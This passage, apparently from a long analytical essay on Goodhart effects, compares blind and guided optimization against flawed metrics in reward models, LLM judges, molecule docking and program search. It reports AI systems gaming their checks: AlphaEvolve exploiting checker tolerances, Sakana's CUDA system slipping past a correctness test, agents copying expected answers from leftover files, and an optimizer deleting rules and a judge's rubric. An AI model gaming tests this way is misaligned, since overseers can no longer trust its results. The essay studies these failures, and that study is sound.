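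A penalty on KL divergence can restore this protection, because the divergence rises fastest when options move in directions where the generator rarely varies. If the options are normally distributed and the search finds the exact optimum under the penalty, quality and error make up the same shares of the gain as in blind selection.

### When quality runs out first

True quality also makes up a smaller share of the score if quality has a limit and error doesn't. If both have variance 1, as before, but quality can't exceed 4, the best of 10,000 blind draws has a quality of about 2.7, so the limit hardly matters. A guided search reaches the limit at a score of 8, where quality is half of the score. Every point beyond that is error, so at a score of 20 quality is only a fifth of the score.

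Quality only stalls in this example, but it can fall when adding error leaves less room for quality. Suppose an ad has room for 100 words. Each honest word adds 1 to both quality and the score, while each misleading word adds 1.2 to the score and nothing to quality. A search that follows the steepest rise in the score adds both kinds until the ad is full, with about 45 honest words and 55 misleading ones, and a score of 111. From then on it can raise the score only by replacing honest words with misleading ones. By the time the score reaches its maximum of 120, quality has fallen from 45 to 0. Blind sampling with enough draws would select the same ad, but only once the generator had written 100 misleading words in a row.

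*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this mechanism in general. If an agent's reward is a sum over the actions it takes in each situation, the reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Steepest ascent on a metric that roughly agrees with the goal raises true reward at first. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower true reward.

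The researchers tested this on small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with metrics made by mixing the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward peaked and then fell as the researchers optimized the metric harder. A decline is therefore possible with linear rewards, but most experiments in this sample did not show one.

### Exploits that score no higher than right answers

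A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives an exploit and a correct answer the same reward, so it is less obvious why training should favour the exploit. An ideal optimizer would multiply the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and uses an exploit 1% of the time, this would raise correct answers to 91% and exploits to 9%.

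On a harder question, the same optimizer does harm. If the generator produces a correct answer once in 10,000 tries and an exploit once in 100, the model ends up using the exploit 99% of the time. Error is easier to increase than correctness here because the generator produces exploits more often than correct answers.

Moya and colleagues derive conditions under which training favours exploits over correct answers with the same reward. One reason to expect this in practice is that a language model uses the same weights for every question. Each question needs its own correct answer, but a trick like writing "python" works on all of them, and each success makes the model more likely to use it on the others.

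### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are still among the most direct comparisons of blind and guided optimization. The experiments used the same kinds of reward model for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. The two methods gave similar curves when the gold model's score was plotted against the smaller reward model's score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but then reached a higher peak in the gold score.

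The methods differed in how quickly they moved along the curve. With reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling its square root, d, took about twice as many steps. With best-of-n, doubling d from 2 to 4 means increasing n from about 150 to about 24 million. These figures can't be converted into a ratio of speeds, because a given d doesn't have the same effect under both methods, but they fit the linear objection fairly well. Guidance made high scores much easier to reach without making a given score much more misleading.

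The generator's size made little difference to the gap under reinforcement learning, as under best-of-n, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger generator to overoptimize faster. The larger one even moved less per training step. These results are reassuring, but they come from two sizes of a model that is now very old.

Some newer evidence points the other way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. The study used fixed sets of answers, so it doesn't show what would happen in training, but it suggests that a stronger generator can start with many more exploits.

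Gao and colleagues also calculated what retraining the reward model during the search might achieve. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β again depend on the reward model. If one covers the distance d in k equal stages with a newly trained reward model for each, the formula gives an extra β·d·ln k. Retraining helps because a new model needn't repeat its predecessor's errors. It leaves unchanged the part of the gap that the team calls regressional. This result assumes that α and β stay the same after every retraining and that the distances simply add up, and the team did not test it.

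### A model with five outputs

Wahi compares blind and flexible optimization in a model with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. The metric overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the generator produces. A random draw has an average true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n, the blind method, raises this average to 0.68 at n = 8, but larger n lowers it. The flexible method multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. It raises the average to 0.67, but stronger optimization then lowers it.

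The two methods also do about the same damage at the same score. At the strongest setting Wahi tried, the flexible method has an average score of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.40. Best-of-n gives the same two figures at n = 50. With another metric, which overrates the most common output, both methods lower the true reward from the start. But the model covers only the end results of the two methods, not how many scores a real search would need to reach them.

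### Searches that found little

Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that a reward model would greatly overrate. They used Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two reward models they had tested for heavy tails, and repeatedly replaced individual tokens in a sequence of up to 133 tokens. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from an ordinary chat model.

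The chat model would practically never write that sequence, which had a log-probability of about −1,340. If a model produced it 1% of the time and otherwise wrote normally, its average score would rise by only 0.02, and its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats. Keeping only the top-scoring one in about 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary texts would produce the same divergence but raise the score far more.

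This is evidence that huge errors are hard for that search to find, but it covers only one reward model and one method. Other metrics have exploits that a language model can produce much more easily than Kwa and colleagues' sequence. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to accept answers that opened the way reasoning typically does. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

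Guided search also had little advantage over random search in an experiment on predicting which research papers a conference will accept. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), an adaptive search and a random one edited papers to raise their scores from the same fixed model, a stand-in for two published predictors. With a budget of 512 each, the adaptive search raised the score by 0.064 standard deviations and the random search by 0.053. The difference was statistically clear but tiny, and neither search detectably raised the scores given by the two published predictors. The edits had to preserve the paper's meaning, which may have left the adaptive search little to build on.

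### Stronger search with the same metric

Harder optimization can make results worse even when the metric stays the same. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), robots planned their movements using scorers learned from preferences. Hard search succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on a drawer task and in 6 of 10 on a plate-sliding task. With the same scorers, planners whose search strength had been calibrated on separate data succeeded in every run. But the experiment varied how hard the planner searched and did not compare guided search with blind sampling.

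Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closer to that comparison. They simulated 32 sets of real regulations, leaving out the later amendments that had closed loopholes. A language model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the outcomes. The team then counted how many of those loopholes each method rediscovered with the same number of proposals.

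| Method | Use of earlier results | Loopholes found | Strategies matching a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting | Added to the prompt | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolution | Used to combine and vary strategies | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Used to update the model | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Guiding the search did not by itself uncover more loopholes here. Evolution found about as many as blind sampling, and repeated prompting found fewer. Reinforcement learning found the most, but only 7.5 percentage points more than blind sampling.

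The experiment probably understates the effect of guidance. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole during reinforcement learning, the system added a rule against it before the next round. Repeated prompting received the same growing list of rules. The search therefore couldn't keep refining a successful exploit, which is where guidance should help most. The number of loopholes found also doesn't measure how far each one raises the score. In a simulation of social media engagement, reinforcement learning reached about 25 times the highest score from repeated prompting.

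## Guided search in molecule design, program search and agent patches

In drug design, researchers have disagreed about whether a guided search exploited its metric or only picked up chance errors in it. A generator proposes molecules, and a predictor trained on past laboratory results scores how likely each one is to act on a chosen protein. Making and testing a molecule is slow, so the search may run for a long time on predictions alone.

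In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) devised a check that needs no laboratory. They took public test results for three proteins, split each dataset in half and trained three predictors per dataset. They trained the first on one half and used it to guide the search. They trained the second on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. All three were random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

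Three search methods used the first predictor's scores. A genetic algorithm mutated and recombined molecules, a language model was repeatedly retrained on its own best molecules, and a swarm of points moved through a numerical map of possible molecules. As each search went on, the first predictor's score rose, while the other two predictors' scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues reasoned that if the molecules were really active, the other predictors should also have scored them highly. They concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model or of one half of the data.

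### Predictors that already disagreed

That conclusion depends on the predictors giving similar scores to ordinary molecules. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) tested this on a tenth of each dataset, set aside before training. None of these molecules came from a search, but for those the first predictor scored highest, its scores differed from the third predictor's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, the first predictor's highest scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the third predictor scored those molecules below 0.2.

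The team then calculated what control scores to expect at each stage of the search. For each optimized molecule, they used the control scores of set-aside molecules that the first predictor had rated equally highly to calculate a range that should contain 95% of control scores. The control scores in the searches never fell below that range.

This makes the effect look less adversarial. If the searches had found special weaknesses in the first predictor, an optimized molecule should have a larger gap than an ordinary molecule with the same score, and the team detected no such excess. The gap looks more like the shrinkage expected in any score selected for being high. The EGFR data contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half had about 20 active examples. Chance determined which ones fell in each half, and training on them gave the predictor a fixed error. The search raised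 this error along with the real signal, but apparently in the same proportion as picking the top scorers from a list would have.

The test was not very sensitive, though. The 95% range describes individual molecules, but the team compared it with curves averaged over whole runs. An average can drop well below its expected value and still lie inside a range meant for individuals. High-scoring ordinary molecules were also so scarce that the team had to add close chemical variants of them to get smooth estimates. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited biases.

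They also ran the searches on two tasks where the predictors agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For the other, they reused the original dataset for the protein JAK2 but made the random forests less prone to fitting single examples. The large divergence disappeared in both tasks.

This is good evidence that poorly matched predictors caused much of the original gap, but two other explanations remain possible. The team also started the searches from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues started from a random sample of a large database. And when molecules in one half of the data closely resemble molecules in the other, the two predictors are more likely to make the same mistakes, so a search could exploit a shared mistake without making the predictors disagree.

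The molecules suggest that something like this happened. Even in the tasks where all the predictors agreed, the language model produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which chemists would not regard as plausible drugs. None of the predictors measured stability or ease of synthesis, so their agreement couldn't reveal this failure.

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, argue that two errors occur together. The first arises because the predictor is trained on a limited sample. The second arises because the predictor cannot match the truth everywhere, and it tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the training data. They measured both errors in a simulation that treated a predictor trained on a large database as the truth. With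 128 training molecules, the second error was roughly twice the first.

The generated molecules also changed little from one training sample to another. The first error therefore came mostly from training the predictor on too few examples, and the search had done little to tailor its molecules to the quirks of a particular sample. This supports Langevin and colleagues' reading. But each molecule in the simulation was only one chemical reaction away from its starting point, which left little room for such tailoring.

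### Large, greasy molecules

A docking program needs no training data of this kind. It fits a molecule into a model of the protein's binding pocket and estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. The estimate tends to favour large, greasy molecules, which stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly.

Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, deliberately had a generator called Saturn optimize only the docking score. Saturn guides its search with reinforcement learning. After scoring 10,000 molecules, it roughly matched the best docking scores of earlier methods, most of which had used 400,000. The molecules with the best docking scores were heavy, greasy and low in drug-likeness, a score from 0 to 1 based on properties such as weight. This was a single run, and nobody made the molecules, so the independent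 check on them was chemical knowledge.

The researchers then added other objectives. In the table below, a molecule has a synthesis route if a planning program found a way to make it from purchasable ingredients. GraphGA is a genetic algorithm, and RGFN assembles molecules using known reactions.

| Method and objectives | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness | Share with a synthesis route |
|---|---|---|---|
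| GraphGA, docking only | 521 | 0.32 | 0% |
| RGFN, docking only | 526 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Saturn, docking and synthesis route | 442 | 0.36 | 84% |
| Saturn, docking, synthesis route, drug-likeness and simple structure | 368 | 0.70 | 91% |

The two Saturn rows are the fairest comparison because both runs scored only 1,000 molecules, while the earlier methods scored 400,000. Requiring a synthesis route left drug-likeness low, and it rose only when the researchers added it to the objective. That addition also reduced the average number of distinct molecules with very good docking scores from 49 to 4. Once drug-likeness is part of the objective, it is no longer an independent check, because a search can exploit errors in the drug-likeness score too.

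Docking scores can favor large molecules even when no generator is involved. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* describes a screen of existing drugs against several bacterial proteins. For every protein, drugs with more heavy atoms tended to get better scores, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.78 (lower docking scores are better), and the same few large drugs topped the lists for unrelated proteins. Known antibiotics such as trimethoprim, which bind through small, specific networks of contacts, ranked in the middle. This is the same sort of fixed error as in the Saturn case, but a generator can keep adding atoms, while a screen of existing drugs is limited to the largest one on its list.

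### Rare artifacts in libraries of billions

Chemists can now dock billions of molecules that suppliers could make on demand. The molecules are listed in advance and the program scores them all, so this is blind selection. According to *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), rare artifacts that "cheat our scoring functions" can dominate the hit lists as the libraries grow.

The arithmetic is the same as for exploits found by blind sampling. Suppose one molecule in ten million has a scoring error large enough to rank it above every molecule without such an error, and a laboratory can afford to make the top 100. About one of those 100 will be an artifact if the library holds ten million molecules, and nearly all of them will be if it holds a billion.

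In a 2024 study, Brian Shoichet and colleagues rescored top-ranked molecules with a second program that treats the surrounding water differently. Their prospective test, summarised in Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), used 128 very high-scoring molecules from a screen of 1.71 billion against a bacterial enzyme. The second program flagged 39 as suspicious, and the team then made and tested all 128. None of the 39 had any effect at the concentration tested, while 51 of the other 89 did.

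This is the strongest check on molecules described here because it measured real activity. The results depended heavily on the choice of second program. A different water model caught at most 24 of the inactive molecules and wrongly flagged 9 active ones. A binding energy calculation that required far more computing caught 37 and flagged no active ones. In older screens against nine other proteins, rescoring flagged one potent molecule as a likely artifact for each of three proteins, so the filter sometimes discards good options.

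The evidence supports a fixed error in the scoring program and selection made without knowledge of that error. Nobody searched for the program's weak points, despite the talk of cheating. Bigger libraries are not necessarily a mistake, since *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites screens in which laboratory hit rates and potencies improved with library size.

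The ChemSTEP paper also describes methods that use earlier results to find most of the top scorers while docking only a small part of the library. If these guided searches work as intended, they will also find the artifacts sooner, but because they search a fixed list, they can't find worse artifacts than a full screen would.

### Loopholes in program search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to modify a program, scores the result and makes further changes to the best programs. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner report using it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on a few. It was also very good at finding loopholes in the programs that checked its answers, typically where a checker tolerated small numerical errors or tested a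 condition at only a limited number of points.

In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The checker accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. If four corners lie within a ten-billionth of one another, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a ten-billionth. The mathematicians saw that this answer was worthless, but the checker would always have accepted it.

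This is a clear case of an adversarial effect in the wide sense. Scattering points at random over a square of side 1 would put four particular points that close together less than once in 10^58 tries. If the score reflects how unequal the distances are, moving the points towards each other improves it gradually, so a search can build on partial success. We can't tell from this example how much the feedback mattered, because a language model might well write such a program on its first attempt, and the researchers did not run a blind sampler with the same checker for comparison.

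In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a similar system for GPU code, the programs that run on the chips used for training AI models. Its AI CUDA Engineer evolved programs with a language model, tested whether their output was correct and rewarded speed. Sakana reported programs 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Within days, an outside user ran a program with a large reported speed-up and found that it was about three times slower than the standard version. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some code avoid the correctness check.

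Random variation in timing measurements doesn't turn a threefold slowdown into a large speed-up. The flaw was a fixed error, so it took a different test to expose it. Because the search was guided, this is probably also an adversarial effect in the wide sense, though again there is no blind baseline.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops worked on tasks with clear right answers, where the main danger was choosing an option that had scored well by luck. If another language model judges the answers, its errors are another danger. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops, mostly to review contracts. It lists eleven kinds of failure, which don't all have the same cause.

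The clearest adversarial effect is the case already mentioned, in which a prompt revision scored well by using keywords the judge favoured. Nobody had directed the optimizer to this bias, but the bias was the same in every round and the optimizer had information about which explanations failed.

In another case, the optimizer was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the placeholder. This was a fixed error too, but exploiting it took only one bad patch and a rule for keeping the best score, so blind sampling of patches could have done the same.

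A third failure began when a data-processing bug labeled an agreement compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent lost points for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In a single evaluation, the bad label would have produced only one wrong score, but the optimization loop made the agent worse at its job.

In some early runs, agents had access to files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, while the same agent scored 68.1% without the files. These agents didn't need feedback from earlier scores because the files gave them direct knowledge of the metric. It is hard to say whether they had a goal of their own. This case fits a category in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026)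 for exploits that act on the tools, logs or tests around a task, such as rewriting the tests.

A badly written test case exposed the copying. The agents with file access passed it, even though it required them to flag a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would support.

### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

Wahi also tried to fix the judge that rated code. After its instructions were adjusted on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The drop looks mostly regressional. A judge with a true agreement rate of 52% would match at least 12 of 15 ratings about once in 40 tries, so trying a few dozen versions of the instructions could produce the 80% result by luck. Part of the drop may also come from differences in the reference ratings, since senior engineers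 rated 15 of the directories and a language model calibrated to their ratings rated the other 39.

Wahi then ran six versions of the judge on all 54 directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to make it less lenient | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with certain memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
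| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output was the only reliable gain. The first claim is well supported, at least for these four attempts, but the second is less certain. The reported gain of 9.3 percentage points is relative to round 5, the worst of the six. Compared with the original rubric, the judge matched three more directories, which would not be statistically significant even if the new order had spoiled none of the earlier matches. The lower average error is some evidence that the new order helped, and a judge that has to give its reasons before its score can't invent them afterwards to fit it. But round 6 is also the best of six results on the same 54 directories, so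 the optimizer's curse may have inflated its apparent gain.

On the largest suite, however, the gain carried over to cases the optimizer never saw. The suite had 100 cases, and the optimizer worked on 81 of them. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on those 81 and by 10.5 on the 19 unseen cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of real generalization. It makes luck with the 81 cases a less likely explanation, although 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. It doesn't rule out exploitation of the judge, because the same kind of judge scored both groups.

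### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a fixed formula, with no judge model, that gave credit for citing cases, using legal terms and writing at length. They recorded correctness separately and did not use it in training.

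Over about 15,000 scored answers, the formula's reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed close to zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model had stopped giving answers. It gave a properly formatted yes or no 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% of the time afterwards.

The average true reward changed little during this collapse because it is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the test questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about +0.03. Guessing on yes-or-no questions and not answering at all both score about zero, so someone who watched only the reward curve would have missed the collapse.

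Training limited each answer to 256 tokens, and the model had to put its yes or no at the end. The formula kept rewarding extra length well beyond that limit. Answers grew to an average of 250 tokens in the second half of training, and the limit often cut off the final line. Sahoo and Shenk therefore can't tell whether the model learned to avoid giving a yes or no, or reached the limit before it could give one. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations.

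They also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to a formula like this one, assuming that citations, legal terms and length don't depend on whether the model answers. Under that assumption alone, the formula gives the same reward whether or not the model answers. Not answering earns more only if texts with an answer are shorter or contain fewer of the rewarded features, or if the answer takes up space that could have earned more reward. The last of these happened here because of the length limit.

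After training, the model answered too few questions to give much evidence of whether it had become worse at law. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 test questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but on a smaller set it answered five and got one right.

This is an adversarial effect in the wide sense, because the search was guided and the formula's error was fixed. It is unusual, though, because the formula hardly measured legal skill to begin with. The correlation between its reward and correctness stayed close to zero throughout training. In the molecule and contract cases, the search could use real information in the metric before or alongside its errors, but here it could gain almost nothing except style and length.

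## Which errors more data can remove

Whether more data shrinks the adversarial effect depends on the kind of data. The firm can show the same ad to more people, or add emails to the test set for its sorting program. If a judge model scores its ads, the firm can train the judge on more ordinary ads, or on the ads from its own search and their actual sales.

### Measuring the same option again

Suppose every measurement of an ad contains the same fixed error b, plus a fresh random error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of m measurements then has a mean squared error of

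σ²/m + b².

The random errors partly cancel, but b is in every measurement and therefore in the average too.

For the winning ad in the opening example, which had an underlying click rate of 4.6%, b was 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 viewers, the random error has a standard deviation of about 0.66 points, and the typical total error (the square root of the formula) is 1.64 points. The total error falls to 1.51 points with 10,000 viewers and 1.50 with a million. The random error and b are equal at about 200 viewers, so almost all the firm's spending beyond that goes toward measuring a misleading number more precisely.

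A fixed error that was the same for every ad would not change the ranking. Errors that differ between ads do harm because selection favours the ads with the largest errors.

### Asking more judges

A judge model that always gives the same text the same score has no random error to average out, so asking it again is useless. The firm could ask several different models instead and average their scores. Suppose it asks m of them, each with error variance σ², and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

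ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The panel's average has the same variance as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges, and that number can't exceed 1/ρ however many judges the firm adds.

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

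Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

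Three newer studies directly measured ρ for panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for e-commerce data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers.

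| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Worth in independent judges | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
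| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings.

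Highly correlated judges can still be accurate, because the floor is ρσ² and accurate judges have a small σ². GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to far more independent judges than these three, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges share a weakness the others lack, the measured average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

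The floor limits how much extra judges can reduce the winner's gap. In the earlier case of 10,000 options, where true quality and one judge's error both have variance 1, the shrinkage formula gives a gap of 2.7 with one judge. Three independent judges would cut it to 1.1, but three with ρ = 0.56 would cut it only to 2.1, and an unlimited number of them would still leave 1.7. This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are as correlated on the winner as on ordinary options. A search against the whole panel would favour options that all the judges overrate, so the true gap could be larger.

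### More test items

Adding test items can shrink even an error that a guided search has built on for many rounds. In Hu and Tang's loops, for example, results were overstated far less with 256 tasks than with 16.

Hu and Tang later doubled the number of runs in which Qwen3.5-4B started from a good instruction. In this partly exploratory analysis, the reported gain with 16 tasks exceeded the real gain by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1.4 and 1.5 points. They also started GEPA from its own best program. With 16 tasks, its validation scores implied a gain of 25.0 points on both datasets, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. With 256 tasks, the implied gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

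So the claim that data can't shrink the gap from a guided search is false when the error comes from having too few items.

Adding more items doesn't remove a flaw that all of them share. With Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier, a model that always writes "python" scores 100% whether it is given 16 sums or 16,000.

New items also have to differ from the old ones in a way that would reveal the error. Suppose the firm's email sorter has learned to label emails containing "Tuesday" as refund emails, because a refund offer ended on a Tuesday in the week the test emails came from. The rule would look just as good on another 5,000 emails from that week, but 500 from the rest of the year would show that it is wrong.

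### More examples of ordinary options

A judge model learns from labeled examples, and its errors do not change after training ends. More examples can correct those errors in the next version if the examples include options that reveal them.

Suppose the judge overrates one kind of ad, which makes up a share p of what the generator ordinarily writes. The probability that a random sample of N labeled ads contains none of them is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). It takes 1/p labels on average to find the first one, and about 3/p labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If such ads come up once in 10,000, that is 10,000 labels on average and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

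An exploit is as likely to appear in a blindly sampled candidate as in a labeled ad. The firm has a 63% chance of finding this one among 10,000 labeled ads, and the same chance of drawing it among 10,000 candidates. If the firm labels many more ads than it later draws, the labeled ads will usually include the exploits that turn up among the candidates.

This no longer holds with guided search. A hill climber finds the earlier 20-feature exploit in about 200 tries, but about 10^20 ordinary ads would have to be labeled for it to appear once. Because ordinary data almost never include the exploit, the error would persist whether or not anyone searched for it.

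But counting labels this way assumes that a judge learns nothing about an exploit until it is trained on an example of it. A judge trained on many ads with false deadlines, and many with false sender names, may well give a low score to an ad that has both. How far reward models generalize like this is an empirical question, and the evidence from Gao and colleagues is fairly encouraging.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes experiments that trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons between ordinary answers, then optimized against them. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

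More comparisons helped by showing the reward model new answers, which reduced errors that would have been constant within any one reward model. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The improvement can't have come from averaging out noise in the labels, because the gold model's preferred answer always won the comparison. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on ordinary answers perform equally well under optimization, whether they reached it through greater size or more data.

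More data shrank the effect in this 2022 experiment but did not eliminate it. With 90,000 comparisons, the gold score still rose and then fell.

More data doesn't remove errors in the labels if the new labels repeat them. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The people judging it chose what looked like a grasp, and more labels from the same people, watching from the same angle, would have taught it the same behavior.

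### The data needed for a hundred times as many options

If the firm wants to draw 10,000 ads instead of 100 without widening the gap, the amount of data it needs depends greatly on the kind of error.

For normally distributed random error, the highest of 10,000 draws is about 1.54 times as far above the average as the highest of 100. A firm that tests 10,000 ads instead of 100 therefore needs more measurements per ad to keep the same gap between the winner's measured and true quality. If the measurements are already precise, the gap is nearly proportional to the error variance, so about 1.5 times as many are enough. If they are very noisy, the gap is nearly proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so the firm needs 1.54², or about 2.4, times as many. If true quality and error have equal variance at the start, it needs about 1.7 times as many.

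For fixed errors in a judge model, the guarantee from Huang and colleagues depends on √(n · ε²), where n is the number of generated options and ε² is the judge's average squared error on ordinary options. If n grows by a factor of 100, ε² must shrink by the same factor to keep this term constant. That takes 100 times as many training examples if ε² is inversely proportional to their number, and 10,000 times as many if it is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

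These requirements are for a worst-case guarantee, and a typical judge may need less. But a simple count of exploits gives the same factor of 100. Suppose there are K kinds of exploit, and the judge recognizes a kind after one labeled example. A kind with probability p contributes about p·e^(−pN) to the expected share of exploits the judge still doesn't recognize after N labels. This contribution is largest at p = 1/N, where it equals 1/(eN), so the total is at most about K/(eN). The chance that n draws include an unrecognized exploit is then at most about nK/(eN). To keep this bound constant as n grows, the number of labels must grow in proportion to n.

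If the metric measures the wrong thing, as clicks do for the parcel text, no amount of data is enough.

The factors of 1.5 to 2.4 and 100 don't directly reflect costs, because the firm has to repeat its measurements for every ad, while a judge's training examples serve all the ads at once. With 100 times as many ads, the firm's total number of viewers rises 150- to 240-fold. Random error can therefore be more expensive to reduce, even though it is easier to solve.

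### Labels on what the search found

The firm could also label winning ads instead of random ones. A year of sales figures for one winning ad would reveal an exploit that 10,000 labels on random ads would miss 37% of the time. The firm can then add that ad to the judge's training data and search again.

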